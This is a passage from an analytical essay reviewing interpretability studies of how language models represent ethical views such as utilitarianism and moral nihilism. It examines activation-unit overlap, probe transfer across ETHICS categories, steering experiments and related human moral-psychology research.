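The argument about axes is weaker if a model's own axes are special. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that the axes of the residual stream need not be special, but training may make them so.

The suspected cause is Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models, or one of its relatives. Plain gradient descent moves all the weights in proportion to how much each one affects the error. Adam also keeps a running record for each weight and uses it to scale that weight's steps, so its result depends on the axes used to describe the weights. In small experiments, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that rotating the axes changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size, while gradient descent reached an equivalent solution to within rounding error. The effect can be large in a real language model. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry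 of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that rotating the weights made Adam significantly worse at training a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights.

Both results are about weights, not activations. But the weights that write to the residual stream lie along the same axes as its units, and there is some direct evidence that the units show the same preference. Transformers often develop a few units with activations far larger than the rest. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces these to Adam and similar optimisers. It introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before computing their running averages. Training with OrthoAdam nearly eliminates the oversized activations.

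At least some of these units have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined them in the last layer of many models and found that they make the model more likely to predict frequent words as the next token, although the combined effect of the other units can outweigh theirs. In Pythia-12b, one of the models it examined, most of the oversized units in the last layer were not oversized in earlier layers, which suggests a role specific to producing output.

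So single units in the residual stream can be meaningful, including in the layer where Cintas and colleagues counted them, but these units indicate that a common word comes next. Such a unit could count as salient for all five ethical views simply because matching statements tend to stop where a common word is likely to follow. Oversized units are exceptional by definition, so they probably account for few of the 719, but they show that a unit can have a clear function and still be shared for a reason unrelated to ethics.

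Oversized units distort cosine similarity more than unit counts. If the earlier example had a third unit that both views raised by 50, the shifts would be (50, 3, 1) and (50, 1, 3). Their cosine similarity would rise from 0.6 to 0.998, although the direction (0, 1, −1) would separate them as well as before. A scan based on ranks would count the oversized unit as only one of 4,096. Anyone who compares directions should therefore put the units on a common scale first, or at least check how much of the similarity comes from a few of them.

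However, training with Adam does not make the upward-only scan reliable. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* also found that swapping axes or reversing their signs leaves Adam's solution unchanged apart from rounding. Whether a given unit rises or falls for utilitarian statements is therefore probably an accident of how training started. If two views shift a unit in the same direction, the shift will be downward about half the time, and a scan for high activations will miss it.

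### What can be said for the authors' reading?

The two-unit example makes the choice of axes look worse than it is in practice. With 4,096 units, accidents tend to average out. If two shifts have cosine similarity $c$ and we choose the axes at random, the expected fraction of units that both of them raise is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{2\pi}$$

This comes to 1,024 units for perpendicular shifts, about 1,440 for a cosine similarity of 0.6, and 2,048 for identical directions. A different random choice of axes would typically change these counts by only a few dozen units. So overlap beyond chance is evidence that two directions are close, but it is indirect evidence, and anyone who has the activation vectors can compute the directions directly.

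Some other evidence suggests that individual units matter. In pilot tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liga steered only the highest-ranked single units. This shifted the model's answers to normative questions, and reversing the sign of the intervention reversed the shift. The result fills a gap left by the persona study, but it does not show that each chosen unit is meaningful on its own, because steering the top units is partly a rougher way to steer along the full vector. If the entries of a steering vector follow a bell curve, the largest tenth of them account for about 44% of its squared length, so a vector with only those entries still has a cosine similarity of about 0.66 with the full one.

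In the longer version of their paper, Cintas and colleagues write that a classifier restricted to a persona's salient units does as well as one that uses the whole vector. This result would be more convincing alongside a comparison with a classifier restricted to the same number of random units, because when information is spread widely, any half of the vector may do nearly as well as all of it.

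The scans across topics compared each topic with the other two, and a unit's average activation could hardly be higher for each of the three than for the rest. The lack of any salient unit common to ethics, politics and personality therefore doesn't prove that the scan finds overlap only in some cases. The scans within a topic had no such constraint, because they compared each view with its own non-matching statements.

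Shared units matter in practice mainly because some interventions act on units. If someone fixes the first unit of the two-unit model at its reference value to suppress nihilism, the nihilist shift goes from (3, 1) to (0, 1), but the utilitarian shift also changes, from (1, 3) to (0, 3). The number of shared units therefore matters for such edits, whatever the cosine similarity. Adding a vector along (1, −1) instead moves the activations toward nihilism and away from utilitarianism. The warning from Cintas and colleagues that overlap may hamper fine-grained control is thus more plausible for edits to whole units than for steering along directions.

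### Can the activations tell nihilism from utilitarianism?

The scans behind the 719 shared units never compared one ethical view with another. A second group of scans did. For each view, Cintas and colleagues took matching statements of the other four views as the reference, and then measured how well the scan picked out the statements of the view in question. These are the averages and standard deviations over 100 scans of Llama-3's last layer:

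| Ethical view, compared with the other four | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Moral nihilism | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.93 ± 0.17 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Cultural relativism | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |
| Deontology | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.66 ± 0.22 |

Cintas and colleagues do not state what share of the 200 test statements belonged to the target view. If half did, the nihilism scan selected about 82 statements on average, of which 79 were nihilist, and the utilitarianism scan selected about 54, of which 50 were utilitarian. The relativism scan would have selected nearly every statement, and the deontology scan would have done slightly worse than chance. If the target share was only a fifth, a precision of 0.44 or 0.51 would be well above chance. The results for nihilism and utilitarianism are good either way.

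The utilitarianism scans were less reliable than the nihilism scans, whose precision varied much less. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the utilitarianism average of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.17 means that a minority of those scans had much lower precision. For instance, 85 perfect scans and 15 with a precision of about 0.53 would produce these figures.

Most utilitarianism scans therefore selected almost only utilitarian statements, with few nihilist ones among them, and the reverse holds for nihilism. The two views' representations in the last layer are not identical, even if they overlap, and for many of the statements they differ enough for a fairly crude method to tell them apart.

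The low recall for utilitarianism is harder to interpret. On average, the scan missed half of the utilitarian statements. These may resemble statements of other views, since a virtue ethicist could also express a wish to make people happy. Or, because the scan returns only its highest-scoring subset, it may have found one tight group of utilitarian statements, such as those about total happiness, and left out another group that is just as distinctive in a different way. There is no evidence in the figures that the missing statements resemble nihilist ones in particular.

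Another possibility is that the scans separated vocabularies rather than views. Nihilist statements in the collection call morality "a human construct" and deny that it has an objective standard. These are unusual claims. However, relativists also deny that there are absolute moral principles, and relativist statements were among those that the nihilism scan had to leave out.

The political results fit poorly with the abstract's contrast between this pair and conservatism and liberalism. When the scans compared each political outlook with the other three, precision was 0.57 for liberalism and 0.47 for conservatism. (The table labels the conservatism row with the abbreviation for conscientiousness, but lists it with the political sets.) Conservatism may be hard to isolate because opponents of immigration or of LGBTQ rights are often conservatives, and the mix of test statements may have differed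 between topics. Still, on the study's only direct test of separation within a topic, the supposedly overlapping views were easier to tell apart than the supposedly distinct ones. The paper describes its within-topic results as mixed, attributes this partly to possible overlap in activations, and leaves these scans out of the rest of the analysis.

The two findings are compatible if both views differ from their non-matching statements in many of the same units but by different amounts, roughly like the shifts (3, 1) and (1, 3). One could test this by checking whether the units that distinguish nihilism from the other four views are among the 719, which Cintas and colleagues do not report. Later work on directions has a similar result. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 models and six moral systems, and finds that each system has its own direction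 within a small shared subspace. Its abstract mentions deontology, utilitarianism and virtue, but not nihilism.

The most direct test for nihilism and utilitarianism would be to run a scan with nihilist statements as the reference and utilitarian ones as the target, and to measure the cosine similarity of the two views' shifts. The study does neither. Its scans compare each view with a mixture of four others, so they show that the two views are distinguishable, but not whether nihilism is closer to utilitarianism than deontology or virtue ethics is.

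## Why might utilitarianism and moral nihilism in particular overlap?

Nobody has shown that utilitarianism and moral nihilism share more activation units than other pairs of ethical views do. If they do, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Both views deny that any act is wrong in itself. For a utilitarian only consequences count, and for a nihilist nothing is wrong at all.
- Both are simply talk about morality.
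- One language model wrote the statements for both views, so the statements may share form and vocabulary.
- The model has learned an association between the two views from human writing and judgement.

No published study appears to have tested any of these explanations inside a model. They make different predictions, though, and the wording of the statements and some research on human moral judgement are already evidence against parts of them.

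### Denying that acts are wrong in themselves

A utilitarian and a nihilist would both reject the sentence "Lying is wrong in itself", which a deontologist would accept. If some units respond to this denial, they should be more active for utilitarian and nihilist statements but not for deontological ones. Only units that utilitarianism and nihilism share without deontology could support this explanation, so the 719 units that Cintas and colleagues found for all five ethical views, including deontology, can't be evidence for it.

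Cultural relativism provides another test, because its denial of universal moral standards is much closer to nihilism than any utilitarian belief is. If denial explains the overlap, nihilism should share more units with relativism than with utilitarianism.

The statements themselves point the same way. Cintas and colleagues print one matching and one non-matching example for four of the five ethical views, which amount to this:

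| View | Matching statement | Non-matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral nihilism | There is no objective right or wrong, and people made morality up | Right and wrong exist |
| Cultural relativism | Only custom settles what a society deems right or wrong | Absolute moral truths apply to everyone |
| Utilitarianism | My goal is the greatest total happiness | I should look at average happiness, not the total |
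| Virtue ethics | I should cultivate wisdom, courage and compassion | Following rules matters more than virtue |

The first two rows show nearly the same disagreement, between someone who denies objective moral standards and someone who affirms them. The utilitarian row shows a disagreement between a total utilitarian and an average utilitarian. Ten people with a happiness of 8 each have a total of 80 and an average of 8, while twenty people with a happiness of 5 each have a total of 100 and an average of 5. The total utilitarian prefers the second population and the average utilitarian prefers the first, but neither thinks that any act is wrong in itself.

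This is a problem for the explanation because a unit that tracked the denial of intrinsic wrongness would be about equally high for both utilitarians, which would leave Deep Scan no basis for selecting it. How much this matters depends on how many of the 300 or more non-matching statements are of this kind. Presumably some of the others defend duties or rights.

One could sort the non-matching statements and run the scan twice, using only the average utilitarians as the reference the first time and only the defenders of duties the second. If denial explains the overlap with nihilism, the overlap should be much larger in the second scan. If the overlap is about the same in both, the explanation is probably wrong.

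A public copy of the collection, Hugging Face's *Anthropic-evals-persona*, also lists separate sets for act, rule, total and average utilitarianism, which the persona study did not use. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences, while rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them, so they can call a lie wrong even when it helps. Nihilism should therefore overlap more with act utilitarianism than with rule utilitarianism, although the difference may be small because rule utilitarians also justify their rules by consequences.

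There is weak evidence that relativism activates the same units as nihilism, but less strongly. When scans for high activations compared each ethical view with the other four, nihilist statements stood out and relativist ones did not, as we would expect if this were true. The evidence is weak because virtue ethics and deontology were also hard to isolate, and nobody thinks they are mild forms of nihilism.

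### Talk about morality

A model's representations of any two ethical views probably overlap somewhat, because both views are about morality. That gives no reason to single out utilitarianism and nihilism. If the shared subject is the whole explanation, all ten pairs of the five ethical views should overlap to about the same degree, apart from differences in how many units each scan selects.

The explanation also works only if matching statements are more about morality than the non-matching ones they are compared with, but the printed examples don't seem to fit this. Both nihilism statements use the words "right" and "wrong", and the matching utilitarian statement only describes a goal, with no moral words.

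Statements about taste could directly test whether the units that nihilism and utilitarianism share track moral talk. "There is no objective standard of beauty" resembles the nihilist statement and "My goal is to make this town as beautiful as possible" resembles the utilitarian one, but neither is about morality. If these sentences raise the activation of the shared units, the units don't track moral talk. If activation stays at its usual level for statements about taste and rises for moral statements of every kind, the units probably do track it.

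Steering experiments provide some evidence that directions for different ethical views have a lot in common. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports replications in which the two vectors in a pair mostly moved both frameworks' scores the same way or barely moved them. General moral talk could produce this result, but so could several other things. The result concerns frameworks that compete over what is right, so it may not apply to nihilism.

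### One author for all the statements

Perez and colleagues had a language model write the collection, asking it for statements that a given persona "would agree with, but others would disagree with". Because one model wrote all the statements from the same set of instructions, they are likely to share patterns whatever the view, such as matching statements being more assertive than non-matching ones.

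*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, from a 2024 research training programme, found low-quality questions and various errors in the collection. It also found strongly separated clusters of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole sentences), which suggests that parts of the collection have a recognisable style. It compared model-written questions with human-written ones, so it may not have covered the ethical views, which were all written by a model.

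The format of the items can add further similarities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical item as a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by a fixed pair of answers such as "Yes" and "No". Cintas and colleagues describe using only the statements, so these answers probably did not affect their counts. Researchers who build steering vectors often do include the question and an answer, so they have to make sure that the vector for an ethical view does not partly represent the answer "Yes".

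Shared vocabulary is a less promising explanation for the overlap between nihilism and utilitarianism. The only word the printed nihilist and utilitarian statements share is "is", whereas the nihilist and relativist statements share six, including "morally", "right" and "wrong". These counts are weak evidence because they come from only one example per view, but they show why the explanations are hard to test. If nihilism overlapped more with relativism than with utilitarianism, the cause could be a shared denial of moral standards or just shared words.

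Telling these apart requires statements in which particular words are not tied to a particular view. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses a design that could help. Each persona has a set of statements, and someone with that outlook would agree with about half of them and disagree with the rest. A utilitarian would disagree with "You must keep your promises whatever happens", for instance. Talk of promises and duties therefore appears in the utilitarian set too, so a unit that only tracks words will not separate the utilitarian answers from the others. The personas are utilitarian, deontological, virtue-based and deferential, so someone would have to write a nihilist set.

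An easier test is to have different people write the utilitarian and nihilist statements, with neither group seeing the other's. If the overlap then shrinks to the level of chance, it came from having a common author. If it remains, form and vocabulary explain at most a small part of it.

### An association learned from people

Language models learn from human writing, so if people associate utilitarianism with nihilism, a model may too. Psychologists have found a similar association in how people respond to moral dilemmas.

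In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. One was the footbridge case, in which you can stop a runaway train car by pushing a large stranger onto the tracks. The students also filled in questionnaires about psychopathy, Machiavellianism (being cynical, detached and manipulative) and how meaningless they found life. The researchers suspected that for someone who finds life meaningless, killing one person to save five may become a simple "math problem".

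Students with higher scores on all three questionnaires were more willing to sacrifice the one person:

| Trait | Correlation with utilitarian answers | Coefficient with all three traits, gender and social desirability in one regression |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Life is meaningless | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A correlation of 0.21 means a sense of meaninglessness accounts for about 4% of the variation in utilitarian answers, compared with about 14% for psychopathy. When Bartels and Pizarro included all the measures in one analysis, the link with meaninglessness almost disappeared. Students who found life meaningless also tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.50) and Machiavellianism (0.40), and those traits seem to explain the link.

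The evidence on psychopathy is also mixed. Bartels and Pizarro cite several earlier studies, mainly of psychiatric patients and offenders, that found no reliable association. They suggest that people in those settings may have reasons to give normal-looking answers.

More importantly, finding life meaningless is different from moral nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, which a person can hold without being depressed. The questionnaire includes the idea that life is not worth the effort of getting up in the morning, and scores on it correlate with depression, but a depressed person can still be certain that lying is wrong. So the study found a weak link between utilitarian answers and an attitude related to moral nihilism, and a stronger link between utilitarian answers and callousness.

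### Caring about outcomes or not minding harm

Bartels and Pizarro point out that responses to dilemmas like theirs don't show whether people care about saving five lives or just don't much mind ending one. Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated the two with a method called process dissociation, which uses two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, so someone concerned with outcomes would accept it and someone concerned with rules would reject it. In a congruent dilemma, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so both would reject it.

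Let $U$ be the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer. If it does not, concern for rules makes the person reject the harm with probability $D$, and otherwise the person accepts it. This gives

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$.

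Suppose Anna and Ben each reject the harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas. Anna rejects it in 90% of the congruent ones, so her $U$ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and her $D$ is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Ben rejects it in only 55% of the congruent ones, so his $U$ is 0.05 and his $D$ is 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. They would look equally utilitarian on a test with only incongruent dilemmas, but Anna cares much more than Ben about both outcomes and rules.

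A perfect utilitarian accepts the harm in every incongruent dilemma and rejects it in every congruent one, so $U$ is 1. A nihilist who is asked whether the harm is wrong always says no, so $U$ and $D$ are both 0. The two therefore agree on all of the incongruent dilemmas and none of the congruent ones. If most moral dilemmas in a model's training text are incongruent, like the footbridge case, utilitarians and nihilists will reach the same verdict unusually often in that text. The model could then learn to associate the two views, even though the reasons behind the verdicts have nothing in common.

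Conway and Gawronski found that concern for rules correlated with empathy, and concern for outcomes correlated with enjoyment of effortful thinking. So a person can give a "utilitarian" answer because they care little about rules, without being especially concerned for the greater good.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that sacrificial dilemmas miss impartial beneficence, the part of utilitarianism that calls for equal concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The two were independent in the general population but correlated among moral philosophers. Instrumental harm was associated with psychopathic traits, and impartial beneficence with more empathy.

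This makes the human parallel a poor explanation for the overlap in the persona study. A goal of maximising happiness "across all people" expresses impartial beneficence, the part of utilitarianism that is not associated with callousness. If a model had learned the human pattern accurately, these statements should be further from nihilism than statements that defend sacrificing people. The collection has a set called "ends-justify-means", which is probably closer to instrumental harm, and sets for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and the belief that life has no meaning. If the overlap comes from a learned association, the nihilism units should overlap more with "ends-justify-means" than with total utilitarianism, and utilitarianism should overlap more with psychopathy than deontology does. If neither is true, this explanation loses most of its support.

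A model could also have learned an inaccurate association. People may write about utilitarians as cold calculators whether or not real utilitarians are cold. The vocabulary is also confusing, because psychologists sometimes describe manipulative people as maximising utility when they mean only those people's own utility. For models with public training data, one could count how often "utilitarian" and "nihilist" appear in the same document, compared with other pairs of views.

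### What happens when a model becomes more callous?

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the learned association, although it does not involve nihilism. Berg and Lulla used a sparse autoencoder to find three features in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that were more active when the model answered as a manipulative persona than as a kind one. They then amplified these features and gave the model ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas, five times each.

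The first two columns of numbers below are their results, and the last two follow from the equations above:

| Condition | Accepts harm, congruent | Accepts harm, incongruent | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Weak steering towards dark traits | 18% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Strong steering towards dark traits | 48% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Strong steering away from dark traits | 40% | 36% | −0.04 | 0.62 |
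| Instruction to play a Machiavellian | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Under strong steering, the model accepts harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas instead of a fifth. It would look far more utilitarian on a test like Bartels and Pizarro's. But it also becomes almost as willing to accept harm that achieves little, so $U$ stays near zero and only $D$ changes. This resembles how callousness leads some people to utilitarian answers.

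Elsewhere in the table, weak steering shows the opposite pattern, raising $U$ and barely changing $D$. Steering away from the dark traits also lowers $D$, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. A probability can't be negative, and the negative $U$ here reflects a difference of two answers out of fifty. The test also used only ten dilemmas of each kind. Answers to five trolley-type dilemmas didn't change under any condition, while the three dilemmas that flipped specifically under strong steering involved harm that benefited the person doing it, such as hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

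If this model strongly associated callousness with utilitarianism, we would expect its answers to trolley-type dilemmas to be among the first to change. They were not, which is modest evidence against the association, at least in this model and for these features. A closer test would amplify a feature for moral nihilism and calculate $U$ and $D$ in the same way. If only $D$ fell, that would suggest that nihilism and utilitarian answers are linked through the model giving less weight to rules. A rise in $U$ would be much stranger, because it would mean that amplifying nihilism also made the model give more weight to outcomes.

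### Are the two views even rivals?

As philosophical theories, utilitarianism and moral nihilism contradict each other. Utilitarianism implies that an act is right if no alternative would produce more net good. In any choice between a few options, at least one option meets this condition, so some acts are right, which nihilists deny.

But the goal of maximising welfare does not contradict nihilism. Someone can believe that there are no moral facts and still campaign to make people as happy as possible, because they care about people. They just couldn't claim that morality requires it. Such a person could sincerely make the matching utilitarian statement, which is phrased in terms of "my goal".

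Utilitarianism and moral nihilism largely answer separate questions, so a model could represent the two answers independently. An overlap between statements of the two views therefore need not mean that the model fails to distinguish them. Consider the sentence "Nothing is really right or wrong, but I try to make everyone as happy as I can." If a model represents the views as compatible, probes for utilitarianism and nihilism should both respond strongly to it. If it represents them as incompatible, adding the nihilist half should weaken the utilitarianism probe's response more than adding a neutral clause of the same length would.

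## Can a classifier trained on one ethical view recognise another?

If a model stored utilitarianism and moral nihilism in much the same way, a probe trained to recognise one should also respond to the other. Researchers can easily check this for any pair of views by training a probe on one and testing it, unchanged, on the other. Xu and colleagues did this for five kinds of moral question, but none concerns nihilism, so their results only hint at how a probe would behave with a view that rejects all moral standards.

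### How a transfer test works

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a linear probe's score, $z = w^\top h + b$, into a probability. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. The transfer test applies the $w$ and $b$ learned from one view to scenarios from another and measures the probe's accuracy there. Five views give 25 accuracies, five for probes tested on the view they were trained on and 20 for probes tested on a different view.

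If a model had a single direction for "good" versus "bad", every probe would learn it, and each would classify another view's examples about as accurately as that view's own probe. If the probes' directions were perpendicular, accuracy would be about 50% on a test with equal numbers of both labels. Accuracy far below 50% would mean that the two sets of labels run in opposite directions.

Asymmetric transfer, where A's probe works on B but B's works less well on A, can arise because B is easier to detect, so it does not by itself show that the views have different structures. Suppose that probes reach 95% on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism when tested on their own views, that the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that the noise follows the same bell curve in every direction. The utilitarian probe then gets 79% on virtue and the virtue probe gets 69% on utilitarianism, even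 though the angle between the directions is the same in both tests.

Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a probe's direction can transfer even when its cut-off does not. Suppose a probe gives bad acts a score of −2 and good acts a score of +2 on the view it was trained on, and the other view's question format adds 6 to every score. Bad acts now get 4 and good acts get 8. The probe still ranks every good act above every bad one, but it classifies them all as good with at least 98% confidence, so its accuracy is 50% on a balanced test set.

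### Which probes transferred?

Xu and colleagues tested six models, from Gemma-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, to Qwen-2.5-72B, with 72 billion. Their scenarios came from the ETHICS benchmark, a public collection of moral questions in five categories:

| Category | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Commonsense | Acceptable and unacceptable acts |
| Deontology | Reasonable and unreasonable excuses for breaking a norm |
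| Justice | Just and unjust treatment |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits a described behaviour |

The labels are verdicts within a category, not records of allegiance to an ethical view. A "deontology probe" detects good excuses, which utilitarians can also identify. Even a nihilist could answer the utilitarian questions correctly, because you don't need to believe in moral facts to judge which of two experiences is more pleasant. The labels in the persona study come closer to recording allegiance, since they mark whether a statement fits a given outlook.

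For each model, the researchers compared all the probes at a layer about 65% of the way through the network, because transfer peaked there and declined in later layers as the probes became more specialised. The reported figures are therefore close to the best case. Transfer is weaker at the last layer, where Cintas and colleagues counted shared units.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe got 67% of the virtue scenarios right, while the commonsense probe got 51% of the justice scenarios right. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model does not reduce ethics to a single good-or-bad dimension. The 51% is the better evidence for this, because a shared dimension should have carried over to justice. But the commonsense probe could also have scored 51% if it had found a shared dimension and its cut-off was wrong for justice, since each category has its own question format. Measuring how well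 the probe ranks the scenarios, rather than its accuracy, could distinguish these explanations.

Interpreting the 67% requires knowing how many virtue scenarios have each label, which the paper does not report. In another sample of the same category, used in a study described below, 88.3% of the items were labelled "trait does not apply". With that balance, a probe that ignored the scenarios and randomly answered "does not apply" 72% of the time would also score about 67%. Always giving that answer would score 88%, only 7 points below the 95% that virtue probes reach on their own category.

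The pattern also varies between models, and deontology probes transfer to virtue in only some of them. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on other categories do little better than chance on virtue, although the virtue probe has moderate success on other categories. Virtue is isolated in a similar way in both sizes of Qwen. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe fails on every other category.

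High confidence in wrong answers was more consistent. In transfer tests, Xu and colleagues found gaps above 0.4 between how confident a probe is and how often it is right. For example, a probe that is 95% sure on average but right only 51% of the time has a gap of 0.44. They infer that the categories share structure that triggers confident predictions, but a shift caused by the question format would have the same effect.

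### Do disagreeing probes predict unstable answers?

The researchers then asked whether a model gives less stable answers when its deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. For probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$, they defined a conflict score

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $c$ is a probe's confidence. If the deontology probe gives 0.95 and the utilitarianism probe gives 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, so the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence is only 0.1 and the score falls to 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05. The score is high only when both probes are confident and they disagree.

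The researchers took scenarios that scored in the top and bottom quarters, had the model answer each one ten times with fairly random sampling, and computed the entropy of its choices. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.88 for a seven-to-three split, and 1 for an even split.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation of conflict with entropy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
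| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

These correlations account for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scenarios usually makes a correlation larger than in the full set. Filtering for clear answers also cut the samples for Mistral and Llama from 200 scenarios to 62, a surprisingly large loss given that under 5% of the answers lacked a clear choice.

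A high conflict score may also occur when nothing inside the model is in conflict. Each scenario belongs to one category, so at least one of the two probes is always scoring a kind of question it was not trained on, and probes often give wrong answers with high confidence on such questions.

### What did the later checks change?

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues examined three possible weaknesses. They describe what they found in words, without figures.

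First, they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. A probe for reasonable excuses should give the same result for "I was ill" and "I wasn't well". But the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. This undermines any claim that they detect deontology or virtue as such. It also weakens the argument that uneven transfer rules out surface cues. Cues common to the whole benchmark would make transfer uniform, but each category has its own phrasing, which would produce good transfer between some categories and none between others.

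Second, they steered the models along the probes' directions. The models became more likely to choose answer A or answer B, but their ethical accuracy did not improve. The researchers take this as a sign that the directions are not causally linked to moral reasoning. They may be right, but accuracy would stay about the same even if the models did use the directions. The utilitarian label records whether scenario A is the pleasant one, so a successful probe has to find something like "the answer is A". Adding that direction to every prompt pushes every answer towards A, which helps when A is correct and hurts when B is. A more informative test would swap the letters and check whether steering still favours the same letter or the same scenario.

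Third, they had not controlled for difficulty. An ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the model's answers unstable, without either causing the other. Preliminary analysis suggested that this happens. To rule it out, one would compare equally difficult scenarios, such as those where the model's probabilities for A and B are equally close, and check whether disagreement between the probes still predicts unstable answers. Until someone does this, the correlation is weak evidence of how a model decides.

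The transfer accuracies hold up under all three checks as descriptions of how these probes behave on this benchmark. The finding about confidence also holds up, and it matters to anyone using a probe, whatever its cause. The ethical interpretation of the directions fails, as does the claim that conflict between ethical views makes answers unstable.

### Can a probe read a mixture of views?

Real moral arguments often draw on several views at once, so a probe that can only answer yes or no may be a poor fit for them. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the mix of views. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason in four steps about 1,200 scenarios from three benchmarks. Another language model then divided 100 points for each step among five views: deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism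 (an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to everyone affected) and contractarianism (morality consists of rules that self-interested people would agree on).

The leading view, the one with the most points, changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and only 16% to 18% of the answers kept the same leading view throughout. That is still fewer changes than the 80% expected if the leading view were picked at random from the five at each step. The leads were small. The leading view averaged 36 points, compared with 20 for each view in an even split, so a slight change of emphasis is often enough to change the leader.

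For the two models with accessible activations, Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the five-way mixture. They scored them by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted mixture departs from the real one. The baseline always predicts the average mixture for that step:

| Model | Best layer (of 81) | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
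| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 0.137 | 0.165 |

The probes beat the baseline by 22% and 17%, so the activations contain information about the mixture. A large part of the divergence remains, however. The exact layer matters little in Llama, where 26 of the 81 layers do almost equally well.

The labels add some uncertainty. Human annotators' scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the scoring model's, but someone who gave every view 20 points would reach about 0.90 against a typical mixture such as 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8.

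In a control experiment, the researchers told the models to reason from a single view. On average, utilitarian answers scored 76.5 points for utilitarianism, deontological answers 60.5 for deontology, and contractarian answers only 53 for contractarianism. GPT-5's contractarian answers also scored about 21 points each for contractualism and utilitarianism. Either the model used reasoning from neighbouring views or the scoring model wrongly detected it. In both cases, a classifier trained on these labels would learn to mix the views.

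Huang and colleagues also tested probes trained on Llama on Qwen, and vice versa. These probes did worse than the baseline, with a divergence of 0.182 in both directions, and they conclude that most of the representation is specific to each model. The test doesn't establish this. Both models have 8,192 activation units per layer, but there is no reason to expect unit 500 in one to correspond to unit 500 in the other. If Qwen contained an exact copy of Llama's ethical representation on rotated axes, the transferred probe would still fail.

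The steering results were no clearer. The researchers steered the models with a vector representing the difference between answers that stuck to one view and answers that switched. In unsteered models, answers that stuck to one view were slightly more accurate than those that switched. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and erased it in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, so the vector may not have caused all of the change.

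### A neuron that responds to the dilemma

Instead of a probe, an auditor could use a tool that attaches a written description to each neuron, and look for neurons whose description mentions utilitarianism. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong.

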